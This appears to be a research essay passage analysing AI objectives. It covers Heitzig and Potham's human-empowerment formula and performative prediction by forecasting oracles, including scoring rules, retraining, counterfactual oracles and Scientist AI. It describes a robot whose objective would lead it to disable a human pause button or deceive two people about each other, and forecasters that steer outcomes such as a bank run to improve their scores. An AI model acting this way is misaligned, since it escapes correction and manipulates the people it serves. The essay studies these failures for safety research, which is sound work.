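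Someone who can bring about any of k outcomes with certainty has log₂ k bits of power, so two outcomes give 1 bit and four give 2. Setting ζ above 1 favors reliable outcomes. Suppose a person can only choose between two coin tosses, each with two different outcomes. The person can then reach any of four goals with probability 1/2, and with ζ = 2 the sum is 4 × (1/2)² = 1, which gives 0 bits, the same as for someone with only one possible outcome.

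Heitzig and Potham's 2026 version derives this formula from axioms. One requires that power in two unrelated parts of life adds up, and another requires that delaying every goal equally doesn't change which of two situations gives more power. The axioms don't fix ζ. Heitzig and Potham favor ζ = 2 because a person whose outcome is decided by pure chance among k possibilities then scores −log₂ k, the negative of the score for someone who can bring about any of the k.

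### Adding up people and moments

Let X be a person's effective number of options, which is 2 raised to their number of bits. With the 2025 setting for aversion to inequality, the robot's penalty at each moment grows with the sum of 1/X over everyone. If two people have two options each, the sum is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. If one of them were left with a single option, that person's term alone would be 1, so no gain for the other could bring the sum back down to 1.

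This protection weakens as more people benefit. With three people who have two options each, the sum is 1.5. Leaving one person with only one option lowers the sum, which counts as an improvement, if the other two end up with more than four options each. A stronger aversion to inequality protects against larger groups, but at any fixed level of aversion, a large enough group's gains can still outweigh the loss of one person's last choice.

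Leaving some people out of the sum is worse, because helping one person can disempower another. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained simulated assistants to increase one user's influence over future states on a grid with movable boxes. A bystander lost influence in 27 to 96 percent of the generated layouts, depending on the assistant's objective and abilities. The user and the bystander followed fixed policies, so the losses did not come from either of them reacting strategically.

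The robot in the 2025 version computes a long-term score by applying an exponent of 1.1 to each moment's sum and adding up the results, with less weight on later moments. The exponent penalizes sharp drops in human power. The robot then chooses actions at random, favoring those with better scores, instead of always taking the best one. At the setting used in the paper, an action with half the expected penalty of another is 32 times as likely to be chosen. The stated reason for this randomness is that the formula will almost certainly miss some aspects of power, and maximizing it without restraint could damage those.

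### Two doors

The 2025 version can compute people's behavior before the robot's policy, partly because it fixes people's beliefs about one another. Their expectations of the robot don't depend on its policy either. They judge each of their own actions by the worst thing the robot might do among the actions it has not publicly ruled out. They then choose by logit response, mixed with some habitual behavior.

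Suppose a person wants to go outside and picks one of two heavy doors, while a robot picks one to hold open. If each best-responds to the other, both choosing the left door is an equilibrium, and so is both choosing the right. In a third equilibrium, both choose at random and pick different doors half the time. Quantal response continuation can't break the tie between left and right.

The cautious person expects the robot to hold whichever door they don't choose. Both doors therefore look worthless to them, so the human model predicts a random choice and a success rate of one half. If the robot makes a binding announcement that it will hold the left door, the left door becomes worth 1 to the person and the right door 0. A perfectly rational person then goes left and always succeeds. At λ = 3, the person goes left 95 percent of the time. The robot may still choose at random which door to announce,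 but this doesn't lower the success rate because the person hears the announcement before choosing.

A person's habits can determine which door the robot commits to. If the person takes the right-hand door out of habit a fifth of the time and otherwise responds with λ = 3, committing to the right-hand door succeeds 96 percent of the time and committing to the left-hand door only 76 percent. The robot therefore commits to the right-hand door. Heitzig and Potham make the same argument about which side of the road a robot should drive on.

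They say they assume the worst case to give the robot an incentive, not for realism. Ruling out actions can only improve what a cautious person expects, so the robot has a reason to make its behavior clear. In another example, the robot can do task A at once, which leaves the person with 0 bits, or let the person choose between A and B with two buttons. If the buttons have no labels, the person gets the task they want only half the time, which is worth −1 bit at ζ = 2. Labeled buttons are worth 0.86 bits at λ = 3, and they beat simply doing A whenever λ is above about 0.9. Replacing the worst case with an average over the robot's possible actions doesn't change how people treat the unlabeled buttons.

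Both versions also prove that, with one perfectly rational person and a robot that maximizes fully, no policy the robot could commit to at the start does better than the one it would have followed anyway. Heitzig and Potham's 2026 proof requires only that the person consider every action possible until the robot rules it out, not that they expect the worst. In the project game, a commitment let the AI take the 10 points and leave the person with 1. Here the robot's score is the person's own power, so with a single person the robot can't use a commitment to gain at that person's expense.

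A complicated policy is too long to announce, however. A robot with only a few buttons has to choose which policies to put on them, and the paper suggests grouping the person's possible goals with a variant of k-means clustering that starts from randomly selected goals. Such methods often produce different groupings from different starting points, so the buttons the person gets may depend on a random seed.

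### Several solutions in worlds with cycles

If no situation can recur, the program can work backward from the end, computing each value from values it already has, so there is exactly one solution. If a person can return to the same situation, the human model contains a loop even when the robot does nothing, because the value of an action depends on how well the person will act the next time, which depends on that same value.

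Suppose a person wants to get through a door with a faulty lock. Each attempt works 5 percent of the time, and after a failure they can try again or leave for good. With a discount factor of 0.99 per attempt, the probability p that they try is a solution of

p = σ(0.05λ / (1 − 0.9405p))

where σ is the logistic function from the logit rule. At λ = 6.5, the equation has three solutions:

| Tries each time | Eventually gets through |
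|---|---|
| 75% | 13% |
| 93% | 39% |
| 99% | 87% |

A person who will keep trying has good prospects, which makes the next attempt worth choosing, while someone who will soon give up gains little from one more attempt and so is likely to give up. The robot could reasonably conclude either that the person needs help with the door or that it should spend its time elsewhere. All three solutions exist only for λ between about 6.1 and 7.0, a narrow range, but one that overlaps the 3 to 7 that Heitzig and Potham suggest for people who make mistakes 0.1 to 5 percent of the time.

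*An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi and Littman, 2016) had already given an example with two solutions, where a learning program kept bouncing between them. This happens because changing the values of the options also changes how often a logit chooser picks each one, so the average can move by more than any single value did. Under a rule known as ε-greedy, the person takes the best option except for a fixed share of random choices. The average then can't move by more than the largest change in any value, and the solution is unique. A person who chooses at random 10 percent of the time would try the lock 95 percent of the time and get through in 49 percent of cases. Asadi and Littman also constructed a logit-like rule with a unique solution, but its λ varies from situation to situation.

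### An unproved conjecture about continuation

Heitzig and Potham prove that their equations for human behavior always have a solution, which is unique if λ is low enough. For higher λ in worlds with cycles, they conjecture that continuation from random behavior singles out one "principal" solution. They don't prove this, and an example in their supplement casts doubt on it. In that example, a person earns a reward for every step they stay put, and the curve of solutions folds back as λ rises.

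The figures printed for that example don't satisfy its equations. For each λ between about 0.07 and 0.29, the equations have three solutions. The path from random behavior reaches the lowest one first, but the supplement wrongly lists the highest as first. The curve does fold, and a program can follow it around a fold, but in both this example and the lock example, all three solutions lie on a single S-shaped curve. In the lock example, the path from random behavior therefore passes through λ = 6.5 three times, and continuation picks a solution only if it has an extra rule, such as stopping at the first pass.

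That rule would select the person who soon gives up. It would also make the predicted chance of the person getting through the door jump from 17 percent at λ = 6.9 to 93 percent at λ = 7. The paper mentions another path, which keeps λ fixed and raises the discount factor from zero, but leaves open whether it has similar problems. In the lock example at λ = 6.5, this path also leads to the person who soon gives up.

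The robot's own equations contain a further loop, because its policy depends on how much power people have in each situation, and their power depends on what the robot will do there. If the robot is likely to abandon a half-built bridge, the half-built stage gives people little power, so the robot has little reason to reach that stage or continue from it. The usual existence proof doesn't cover these equations, because some of the formulas break down when a value reaches zero. Adding a small constant fixes this, but there may still be several solutions. The solution is guaranteed to be unique only if the robot acts at random, and the paper leaves open whether a learning program would settle on a solution.

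### What the 2026 version assumes instead

Heitzig and Potham's revised theory assumes a finite world without cycles and takes the human model as given. The cautious model is now only an example in an appendix. The solution is found by working backward from the final states, so it is unique for a given human model.

Any world can meet the first assumption if its description includes a clock and a final moment, but what the modeler assumes happens at that moment can then determine the solution. Suppose attempts on the faulty lock end at a distant deadline. If nothing happens at the deadline, the only solution has the person trying about 75 percent of the time in the early rounds. If a locksmith will open the door at the deadline for anyone still waiting, the person tries about 99 percent of the time in those rounds. This remains true however distant the deadline is.

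Taking the human model as given also leaves part of the problem to whoever supplies that model. If people could settle on driving on either side of the road, the model must already include which side they use.

### Five runs in one gridworld

The only experiment so far is in Heitzig and Potham's 2025 paper. On a small grid, a locked door separated a simulated person from part of the map, and only the robot could fetch the key. Every open cell counted as a possible goal. The program first learned how the person would behave and then trained the robot with those predictions fixed. In all five training runs, each with a different random seed, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way.

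The result shows that the objective can produce helpful behavior without any information about the person's goal, but it provides little evidence about non-uniqueness. The door was the obvious obstacle, so opening it would increase the person's power under almost any sensible human model. With only one person, there were no mutual expectations to get wrong and no power to divide. The simulated person also explored with ε-greedy choices, which the authors found more stable than logit choices, so the training avoided the logit rule, which can produce several solutions. The 2026 paper has no experiment and leaves empirical tests to a companion paper.

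### How many options to offer

Even with a unique solution, the robot's behavior can depend heavily on the human model. Suppose the robot can offer any number of options, k, each of which attains a different goal. A person with rationality λ picks the one they want with probability e^λ / (e^λ + k − 1). Adding options gives them more goals to choose from but makes every choice less reliable, and their power is greatest at

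k ≈ (e^λ − 1) / (ζ − 1)

With ζ = 2, this gives the following menus:

| λ | Options | Person picks the one they want | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 60% | 1.09 bits |
| 3 | 19 | 53% | 2.40 bits |

If the robot assumes λ = 3 but the true value is 2, the person gets 19 options and picks the right one only 29 percent of the time, which gives them 0.69 bits of power. As the human error rate falls from 5 percent to 0.1 percent, the range the paper suggests, the best menu grows from 19 options to 999. Setting ζ to 3 would halve all these numbers. People would also probably not feel empowered by a menu from which they pick the wrong item almost half the time.

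Whether people can stop the robot depends on the human model too. In one of Heitzig and Potham's 2026 simulations, a person has a power of 100 with the robot running and 90 with it paused. The robot leaves the pause button enabled only if it predicts that the person will press it less than about one time in eleven. The robot could therefore disable the button if people test it often while the system is gathering data.

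The list of goals also leaves room for manipulation. If it divides one aim into many variants and leaves another whole, the first counts for more, much as a duplicate menu entry did in the logit formula. The paper suggests making every state of the world a goal, so nobody has to write a separate list. The result would still depend on how finely the world model divides those states.

### Beliefs the robot can choose

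Fixed beliefs keep the human model simple because nothing requires them to be true. The robot can exploit this if it is able to change what people believe about one another. In the 2025 version, Heitzig and Potham give an example with two perfectly rational people who can each cooperate or defect. These are their chances of attaining their goals, with the first person's listed first:

| | Second cooperates | Second defects |
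|---|---|---|
| First cooperates | 3/4, 3/4 | 1/3, 1 |
| First defects | 1, 1/3 | 1/6, 1/6 |

Each person does best by doing the opposite of what they expect from the other. If their beliefs are correct and neither randomizes, one cooperates and the other defects. With ζ = 2, the sum the robot tries to minimize is then 1 + 9 = 10. But if the robot convinces each person that the other will defect, both cooperate and the sum falls to about 3.6, so the robot's objective favors deceiving both.

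According to the paper, the better outcome might justify the manipulation. Both people end up with a higher chance than the 1/3 they expected. But after a few rounds, each would probably notice that the other always cooperates, and would then want to defect. The human model doesn't include this learning unless someone builds it in.

As a remedy, the authors suggest penalizing the robot when people's beliefs about one another differ from its own predictions. A strong enough penalty would remove the robot's reason to lie but would also bring back the selection problem. If beliefs have to be correct, either person could be the one who defects and is certain to get what they want. The objective treats people alike, so it scores the two outcomes equally, and the robot's announcement or a random seed would decide who benefits.

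The robot's world model can also be wrong without any deliberate deception. Heitzig and Potham warn that training may produce "convenient" but inaccurate models and so lead to wishful thinking, especially about how people behave. In the menu example, a person with λ = 2 and 19 options has 0.69 bits of power, but the robot would calculate 2.40 bits if its model used λ = 3. Its score would rise by 1.71 bits although nobody had become more capable. They call for independent teams to look for such failures in the whole system.

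Heitzig and Potham added in 2026 that such a world model will sometimes have to make predictions that influence what they predict. One remedy they cite is Heitzig's *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026), in which a fixed rule determines a set of answers, so the system has nothing to select.

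## A forecaster whose forecast changes the outcome

One proposal for making advanced AI safer is to build oracles, which answer questions and make forecasts but don't act on their own. People act on forecasts, though, so an oracle influences the world by publishing one. If several forecasts would each come true once people had read them, an oracle whose only objective is accuracy still has to choose among them.

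Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the AI announces a probability p, the real probability of a run becomes

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The product is zero at 10, 60 and 90 percent, so these three forecasts are self-consistent. A forecast between 10 and 60 percent reassures depositors and makes a run less likely than the AI announced, while one between 60 and 90 percent alarms them and makes a run more likely than announced.

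### Scoring a forecast

A scoring rule awards a forecaster points based on the forecast and the outcome. The rule is proper if a forecaster who believes an event has probability q maximizes the expected score by announcing q. It is strictly proper if announcing any other number gives a lower expected score. Developers already train language models with one such rule, the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome.

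The quadratic score is also strictly proper. With two outcomes, it awards

2 × (probability announced for what happened) − p² − (1 − p)²

If the real probability is q, the expected score works out to

q² + (1 − q)² − 2(p − q)²

The last term is a penalty for inaccuracy. The rest depends only on q and is largest when the outcome is certain. A forecaster that can't affect q can only reduce the penalty, so it does best by announcing p = q. But if q = f(p), it can also gain by making the outcome easier to predict.

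| Announced chance of a run | Real chance | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.838 |
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.844 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.820 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.520 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.820 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.892 |

The score gives an honest forecaster no reason to prefer either 10 percent or 90 percent. But an AI that maximizes its expected score will announce that a run is certain. Compared with announcing 90 percent, this gains 0.078 by making the outcome more certain and loses 0.006 in accuracy. The best low forecast, about 3 percent, scores 0.048 less because it leaves the outcome less certain. The AI therefore brings about a run that would otherwise have had an 8 percent chance of happening, even though nobody gave it any preference about banks.

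The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty when an event declared impossible happens, so it keeps the AI from announcing certainty. The AI still steers toward a run: it scores best by announcing about a 97 percent chance of one, which makes the actual chance about 94 percent.

Which outcome the AI prefers depends on exactly how the depositors react. If the tipping point were at 40 percent instead of 60, the curve would be the mirror image of this one, and an AI with the quadratic score would announce a zero percent chance of a run.

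### Why the best-scoring forecast is rarely accurate

Suppose the AI raises its announcement slightly. The expected quadratic score then changes at the rate

4(f(p) − p) + 2f′(p)(2p − 1)

where f′(p) is the slope of the reaction curve. The first term rewards moving closer to the truth, and the second rewards steering. At a self-consistent forecast the first term is zero. The second is zero only if depositors don't react to small changes in the forecast or if p is exactly one half. At 90 percent the slope is 0.64, so each additional percentage point initially raises the score by about 0.01.

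The same conflict arises under any smooth, strictly proper scoring rule. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for a reaction curve drawn at random from a suitably smooth family, the probability that a best-scoring forecast is self-consistent is zero, excluding forecasts that assign some outcome a probability of zero. They also show that for every such rule, the only self-consistent forecast can fail to score best even when the reaction is weak, with a slope below 1 everywhere.

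How strongly a forecast affects the outcome limits how far the announced probability can be from the real one. Suppose there are two outcomes, and let L be the steepest slope of the reaction curve, which gives the real probability for each announced one. Under the quadratic score, the error is at most L times the announced probability's distance from one half, so it never exceeds L/2. Under the logarithmic score, the limit is about 0.22L. If each percentage point in the forecast moves the real probability by at most a fifth of a point, the largest possible errors are 10 points for the quadratic score and about 4.5 for the logarithmic one.

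When L is below 1, there is only one self-consistent forecast. Under the quadratic score, the gap between the announcement and that forecast is also at most L/(1 − L) times the announcement's distance from one half. The earlier forecaster, who announced 83 percent when the self-consistent forecast was 75 percent, reaches both limits.

To see how large errors typically are, Oesterheld and colleagues generated random linear reactions to forecasts with five possible outcomes. In the 948 cases their program solved in time, the straight-line distance between the announced and real probabilities averaged 0.10 and exceeded 0.138 in a quarter of cases. These reactions are artificial, but they weren't chosen to produce large errors.

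### Designing a better score

With two outcomes, a designer who knows an upper limit L on the slope can make the error as small as they like by using a different scoring rule. Oesterheld and colleagues use a rule that gives an honest forecast of p an expected score proportional to exp(Kp), which limits the error to at most L/K. If L is 1/2, setting K to 50 keeps the error to at most one percentage point.

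The drawback is that the stakes become extremely uneven. With K = 50, the penalty for a small mistake is about 4,000 times as large when the real probability is two thirds as when it is one half. An AI trained this way might learn to forecast well only where the stakes are high. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every scoring rule with this kind of accuracy has the same defect, and that the unevenness grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

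Even when the forecaster is almost perfectly accurate, the scoring rule still favors some self-consistent forecasts over others. Under the exponential rule, honest forecasts of a high probability score higher than honest forecasts of a low one. With K set to 125 for the bank run, the AI announces about 91 percent, within half a percentage point of the real chance. If the designer reverses the rule, so that honest forecasts score in proportion to exp(−Kp), the AI announces about 9.5 percent, again within half a point. The designer can therefore decide whether a run is likely, and an auditor who checks only accuracy would approve both versions.

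With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every reaction of a given strength. For weak reactions, the smallest error a rule can guarantee is at least proportional to L. The newspaper would face this limit if it forecast whether there would be a run, a government rescue or neither.

### Retraining on what happened

Many forecasting systems don't calculate the effect of their forecasts. Their developers publish a forecast, record what happens, and fit the next forecast to the new data. With plenty of data, a forecast of p is followed by one of f(p). Perdomo and colleagues, who named the field performative prediction, call a model performatively stable if retraining leaves it unchanged. They call it performatively optimal if it has the lowest expected loss when its effect on outcomes is taken into account.

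Retraining in the bank run ends at 10 or 90 percent, depending on whether the initial forecast is below or above 60 percent, and never compares the two outcomes. From 50 percent, the forecast falls to 32 percent after five rounds and 12 percent after ten. From 70 percent, it rises to 80 percent after five rounds and 88 percent after ten.

Chance can also decide the result. Suppose the AI forecasts runs at 100 similar, independent banks, and its first forecast is 62 percent. The real chance of a run is then 62.4 percent, but in about 27 percent of cases fewer than 60 banks will suffer one, and the next forecast will be below the tipping point. If the developer instead begins with a single bank and fits each forecast to the average of all past outcomes, the forecast after the first outcome will be either 0 or 100 percent.

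A technical choice in the training program can determine whether a forecaster is retrained or seeks a high score. Ordinary training on recorded outcomes treats those outcomes as fixed, so it follows only the accuracy term, 4(f(p) − p), and settles at a self-consistent forecast. A program that tried different forecasts and reinforced whichever scored best would also follow the steering term, which moves the tipping point from 60 percent to about 52. An AI whose forecast starts at 55 percent ends at 10 percent under ordinary training but at 100 percent under the second program.

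A score-seeking AI that can compare all possible forecasts selects the bank run because it scores best, wherever the AI starts. Someone who knew the scoring rule and the reaction curve could predict this. However, Oesterheld and colleagues assume that the forecaster has access to the curve and its users do not, so the choice may still surprise them. Under retraining, the AI does not aim for a particular forecast, and the one it reaches depends on where it starts. The developer can exploit this by starting at 61 percent instead of 59. Depositors can exploit it too, by withdrawing their money while the system is collecting its first data.

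### Making the stable forecast unique

Perdomo and colleagues give εβ/γ < 1 as the condition for a unique stable model. For a single probability and squared error, this means the slope of the reaction curve must stay below 1. In the bank run, the slope peaks at 1.245, near 53 percent, so the condition fails.

A modest change to the example would satisfy the condition. Suppose something the forecast can't affect decides one case out of five, with even odds of a run, and depositors react as before in the other four. The real chance of a run is now 0.1 + 0.8f(p), and the steepest slope is 0.996. The only self-consistent forecast is about 28.5 percent, and retraining leads there from every starting point, although very slowly from some.

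A designer can remove the accidental choice between self-consistent forecasts by weakening people's reactions until only one such forecast remains, but a score-seeking AI can still steer the outcome on purpose. In this modified example, it announces about a 98 percent chance of a run, and the real chance becomes 85 percent. The announcement is off by 13 points, but its expected score is 0.715, compared with 0.592 for the honest forecast.

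When reactions are stronger, finding any stable model can be difficult. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* proves that it is already difficult just above the threshold of 1, even for quadratic losses and linear reactions. The proof starts with a hard fixed-point problem, in which T(x) is the response to x, and replaces that response with a population that moves only a small fraction of the way from x to T(x). This keeps the same fixed points but brings the strength of the reaction to barely above 1. A developer who can learn only by deploying a model and refitting it may need a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

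The difficulty arises only with many parameters or extreme precision, so it doesn't affect a forecast of a single probability. A program can find such a forecast by repeatedly halving an interval that contains a solution. But when there are several solutions, this method also selects one by accident. Announcing 50 percent produces a real chance of 47.6 percent, so the program keeps the lower half of the interval and ends at 10 percent, without finding the solution at 90 percent.

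### Mixtures that are stable when no single model is

Farina and Perdomo allow a mixture of models, which avoids both the hardness and the cases where no stable model exists. They use no-regret learners, whose average loss over many rounds approaches or beats that of the best single model chosen in hindsight. If a developer deploys each model the learner produces and afterward picks among them at random, the mixture is stable, meaning that no single model would have a lower average loss on the data the mixture generates, apart from a gap that shrinks as the number of rounds grows. This holds no matter how strongly or abruptly people react.

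In the earlier example, the outcome is 0 after any forecast above one half and 1 otherwise. If the forecaster retrains on the whole history instead of only the latest outcome, its forecasts approach one half, while zeros and ones remain about equally common. No other fixed forecast would do better on those data.

In the bank run, though, this kind of stability doesn't single out one forecast or even guarantee an accurate one. Suppose the AI tosses a coin and announces either a certain run or no run at all. Its average squared error is 0.07. The best single forecast for the resulting data, about 51 percent, has an average squared error of 0.25. The mixture therefore counts as stable, although one of its forecasts is wrong by 5 percentage points and the other by 8.

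Calibration tests are stricter in this respect, because they require events that the AI forecasts at 90 percent to happen 90 percent of the time. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a forecaster can always efficiently find forecasts that shape outcomes and still pass demanding calibration tests. It also points out that these tests don't account for the possibility of improving performance by steering outcomes. A forecaster that always announces 10 percent for the bank and one that always announces 90 percent are both perfectly calibrated.

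### Learners that shift their own data

A learner that only fits recorded data may start to steer outcomes when its developers change how they train it. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied programs that could improve their results by changing the data they later receive. They call an incentive hidden if a learner behaves as though it didn't exist, and they built two small tests to find out what makes a learner act on one.

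In one test, a program predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so the most accurate prediction for each is 0. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other becomes perfectly predictable in the next round. In the other test, a program plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting earns an extra half point immediately but reduces the next reward by a full point. The program is told to maximize only the immediate reward, so it should always defect.

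Ordinary learners almost always behaved as intended. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large populations, the learners often gave up immediate accuracy or reward for an easier situation later. Only the training procedure had changed, not the loss or the rewards.

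Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, failed the prisoner's dilemma test in three of five runs even without a population, cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time. Selection between learners therefore wasn't the only cause. A program that mostly repeats its last move usually cooperates after having cooperated, so it credits the current move with a benefit that came from the previous one.

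Another simulation modeled a news recommender whose choices affected readers' interests and how often they returned. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed readers' interests more and the mix of readers faster. These extra changes appeared only in recommenders more than 60 percent accurate, which suggests that weaker learners could not learn to gain accuracy by changing their readers.

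As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues rotated learners through separate copies of the environment, so that if one learner improved its future data, another would get the benefit. This mostly worked in the two small tests, although cooperation still reached 20 percent with ten learners and a replacement step after every round. It did not work well for the recommender.

The same thing could happen in the bank run. Suppose a developer runs many forecasters, each for a different newspaper with its own bank, and retrains each one on what happened to that bank. If the developer regularly copies the best performers, a forecaster that has drifted from 90 to 92 percent will tend to displace the others, because its expected score is 0.840 instead of 0.820. Selection then favors exaggeration, even though between selections each forecaster is trained only to fit recorded outcomes.

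Krueger and colleagues used very small learners in environments built to include an incentive to steer, so their results show that steering can emerge this way but not how often it would in a large system. For language models trained as forecasters, the risk may depend on what the training compares. In *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025), a model produces several forecasts and learns from pairs of them, ranked using the actual outcome. If both forecasts in a pair concern the same event, the comparison can't reward either for having changed the outcome. Comparing whole models by the accuracy of their published forecasts, however, could reward steering.

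Training only on historical data may not be a safeguard either. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) warns that a model trained this way could generalize to steering the outcome once it is in use and knows that it can influence it. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a more benign possibility, in which the model has never learned to consider its own influence and adjusts its forecast until it matches what it expects to happen. It would then announce a self-consistent forecast, but which one would depend on the forecast it started from. Both models could give identical answers to every historical question, since those answers could not affect outcomes that had already happened.

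## Proposals to take the choice of forecast away from the forecaster

Oesterheld and colleagues write that a superhuman oracle would ideally not think about how to influence the world at all. Failing that, it should choose good self-consistent forecasts over bad ones. Several proposals try to remove the oracle's choice between forecasts.

An example from Heitzig's *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* helps compare these proposals. A founder asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will also read the answer, which will affect how much they invest and how hard everyone works. With no forecast, the startup has a 40 percent chance of success. A forecast of 10, 80 or 90 percent would be accurate once people reacted to it. If the forecast is repeatedly revised to account for people's reactions, it ends up at 10 percent when it starts below 80 and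 at 90 percent when it starts above 80.

### A forecast for a world in which nobody reads it

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) propose a counterfactual oracle, which forecasts what would happen if nobody saw its answer. Occasionally, at random, a mechanism erases the answer before anyone reads it, and an automatic system waits for the outcome and scores the forecast. When the answer is not erased, the oracle gets zero whatever happens, and it shuts down before people start reading. Because it can earn points only when nobody reads its answer, under a proper scoring rule it does best to report what it expects in that case, so it would tell the founder 40 percent.

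Forecasting what would happen if nobody read the answer removes the choice between self-consistent forecasts, but the forecast is usually wrong once people read it. The startup's chance, for example, falls to 31 percent after a forecast of 40 percent. Armstrong and O'Rourke found the same kind of error when they trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When a forecast was published, the company's profit became 70 percent of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60 percent of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 after a forecast of 6, and only a forecast of 10.5 would have come true. The network's error fell to zero when its forecasts were erased, but not when they were published.

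Heitzig objects that this is the wrong question. Someone who has read the answer knows they are not in a world where nobody reads it, and wants to know about the world they are in.

For some questions, though, the oracle should predict what would happen if nobody read its answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want warnings that help them prevent what is predicted. In that paper's version of the oracle, answers are erased only inside the model the AI uses for planning, so real users always get their answer.

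The loop returns if a mechanism erases the first oracle's answer and people then put the same question to a second one, because the first oracle has to forecast a world in which they read the second answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore forbid asking again after an erasure, but this would be hard to enforce where people can buy forecasts from several companies.

A related approach is to forecast the outcome separately for each action people might take. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives the example of officials who impose social distancing if the forecast chance of many Covid infections is above one half. Distancing then prevents those infections, so no single forecast can be right. The forecaster can instead predict many infections without distancing and few with it. The officials read both forecasts and impose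 distancing, and the forecast for that action comes true.

This works when the forecast affects the outcome only through the action. The founder's oracle could give a chance of success for every total amount invested, but each investor would still have to guess what the others will do, so the investors would face the selection problem themselves. *Joint Scoring Rules* also warns that a predictor can influence which action people take by misreporting some of its conditional forecasts. Misreports about the actions not taken are hard to catch because nobody sees what those actions would have led to.

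### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors let the forecaster consider the effects of its answers, but try to give it no reason to prefer one effect over another. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) sets out their proposal, Scientist AI, and recognizes that even a purely predictive AI could be free to choose which self-fulfilling prophecy to give. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) divides the work between a neural network, the Predictor, which gives probabilities for statements, and outer code, the Scaffold, which controls which probabilities are released.

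The Predictor is trained to output the probabilities that follow from some initial beliefs and a fixed collection of records. Training may not reward or select a Predictor for the effects of its released forecasts. This also rules out choosing between saved versions of the network by their accuracy after release, the kind of selection that led to steering in the experiments of Krueger and colleagues. *The Case for Scientist AI*, from LawZero, the organization developing the system, illustrates the danger with a footballer for Brazil who predicts a defeat and then plays badly to make it come true.

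The Predictor still has to model how its forecasts affect the outcome. It learns to estimate how likely success would be if the Scaffold announced a forecast of q percent. In the founder's case, it estimates 31 percent for q = 40 and 90 percent for q = 90. Each q has one estimate, so multiple solutions arise only when the Scaffold searches for values of q that equal the resulting estimate, which here are 10, 80 and 90.

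Bengio and colleagues require the Scaffold to choose among self-consistent forecasts by explicit criteria that people can audit. If no forecast is self-consistent, the Scaffold can release one that roughly minimizes the gap between the announced probability and the resulting one. In the Covid example, the smallest gap a single forecast can achieve is 50 percentage points, with a forecast of 50 percent, so withholding the answer would probably be better.

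### Who breaks the tie

Bengio and colleagues allow selection by measures of accuracy, but these can't separate forecasts that are all exactly right. If forecasts of 10, 80 and 90 would each come true, a rule that picked the one closest to its outcome would be choosing by rounding error. Bengio and colleagues also allow the Scaffold to prefer the forecast with the lowest predicted probability of harm, which does separate these forecasts.

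With the same Predictor and the same code, the startup's likely fate then depends on how the designers define harm. If they specify "the startup fails", the chance of harm is 90 percent after a forecast of 10 and 10 percent after a forecast of 90, so the Scaffold announces 90 and the startup probably succeeds. If they instead specify "outside investors lose more than $10 million", and investors put in that much only after a confident forecast, the chance of harm is 10 percent after a forecast of 90 and zero after a forecast of 10. The Scaffold then announces 10, and the startup probably fails.

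The design thus moves the choice from the Predictor to whoever writes the rule and defines the harm. Bengio and colleagues accept this, and say that defining harm is a very difficult normative question that they don't resolve. They consider the move safer because people can inspect a preference written into code but may not notice one hidden in a network's weights. Some preference among forecasts may also be desirable. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* notes that even well-calibrated predictions are not always desirable, so accuracy alone is a poor reason to release one.

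*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), an earlier overview by the same group, proposed a different tie-breaker that ignores the consequences of each forecast, such as picking the one that "commits the least about the future". If that means the forecast closest to even odds, the founder would be told 80 percent, the tipping point. Although the rule isn't designed to favor any outcome for the startup, its choice of forecast still determines what happens to it.

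The rule's inputs come from the Predictor, so a Predictor with a hidden goal could distort its harm estimates to steer the choice of forecast. Bengio and colleagues argue that training is unlikely to produce one that causes serious harm this way. Their theorem bounds the probability of a dangerous Predictor by the product of two numbers. The first is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among randomly initialized ones with a similar training loss. The second is the largest factor by which training can raise that share. Neither can be computed directly in practice, but they expect the first to be tiny because a difficult harm requires many coordinated errors. In their example, an AI that checks a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 critical messages for each of 100 users to cause the harm. If 1 percent of Predictors made any given error and the errors were independent, which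 the theorem does not assume, a share of only 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ would make them all.

This argument covers only harms that a single mistaken prediction is unlikely to cause, so it gives less protection against a bad tie-break. If the predicted harm is 2.0 percent for one forecast and 2.1 percent for another, a single error of slightly more than a tenth of a percentage point reverses the choice.

They also try to define what it means for training to be indifferent to consequences. Suppose a marker moves one step left or right in each round. If the forecaster announces a chance between 25 and 75 percent that the marker will move right, that becomes the actual chance, so every forecast in this range is accurate. The forecaster could then steer the marker toward position 5 by announcing 75 percent when the marker is to the left of 5 and 25 percent when it is to the right, while still being accurate every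 time.

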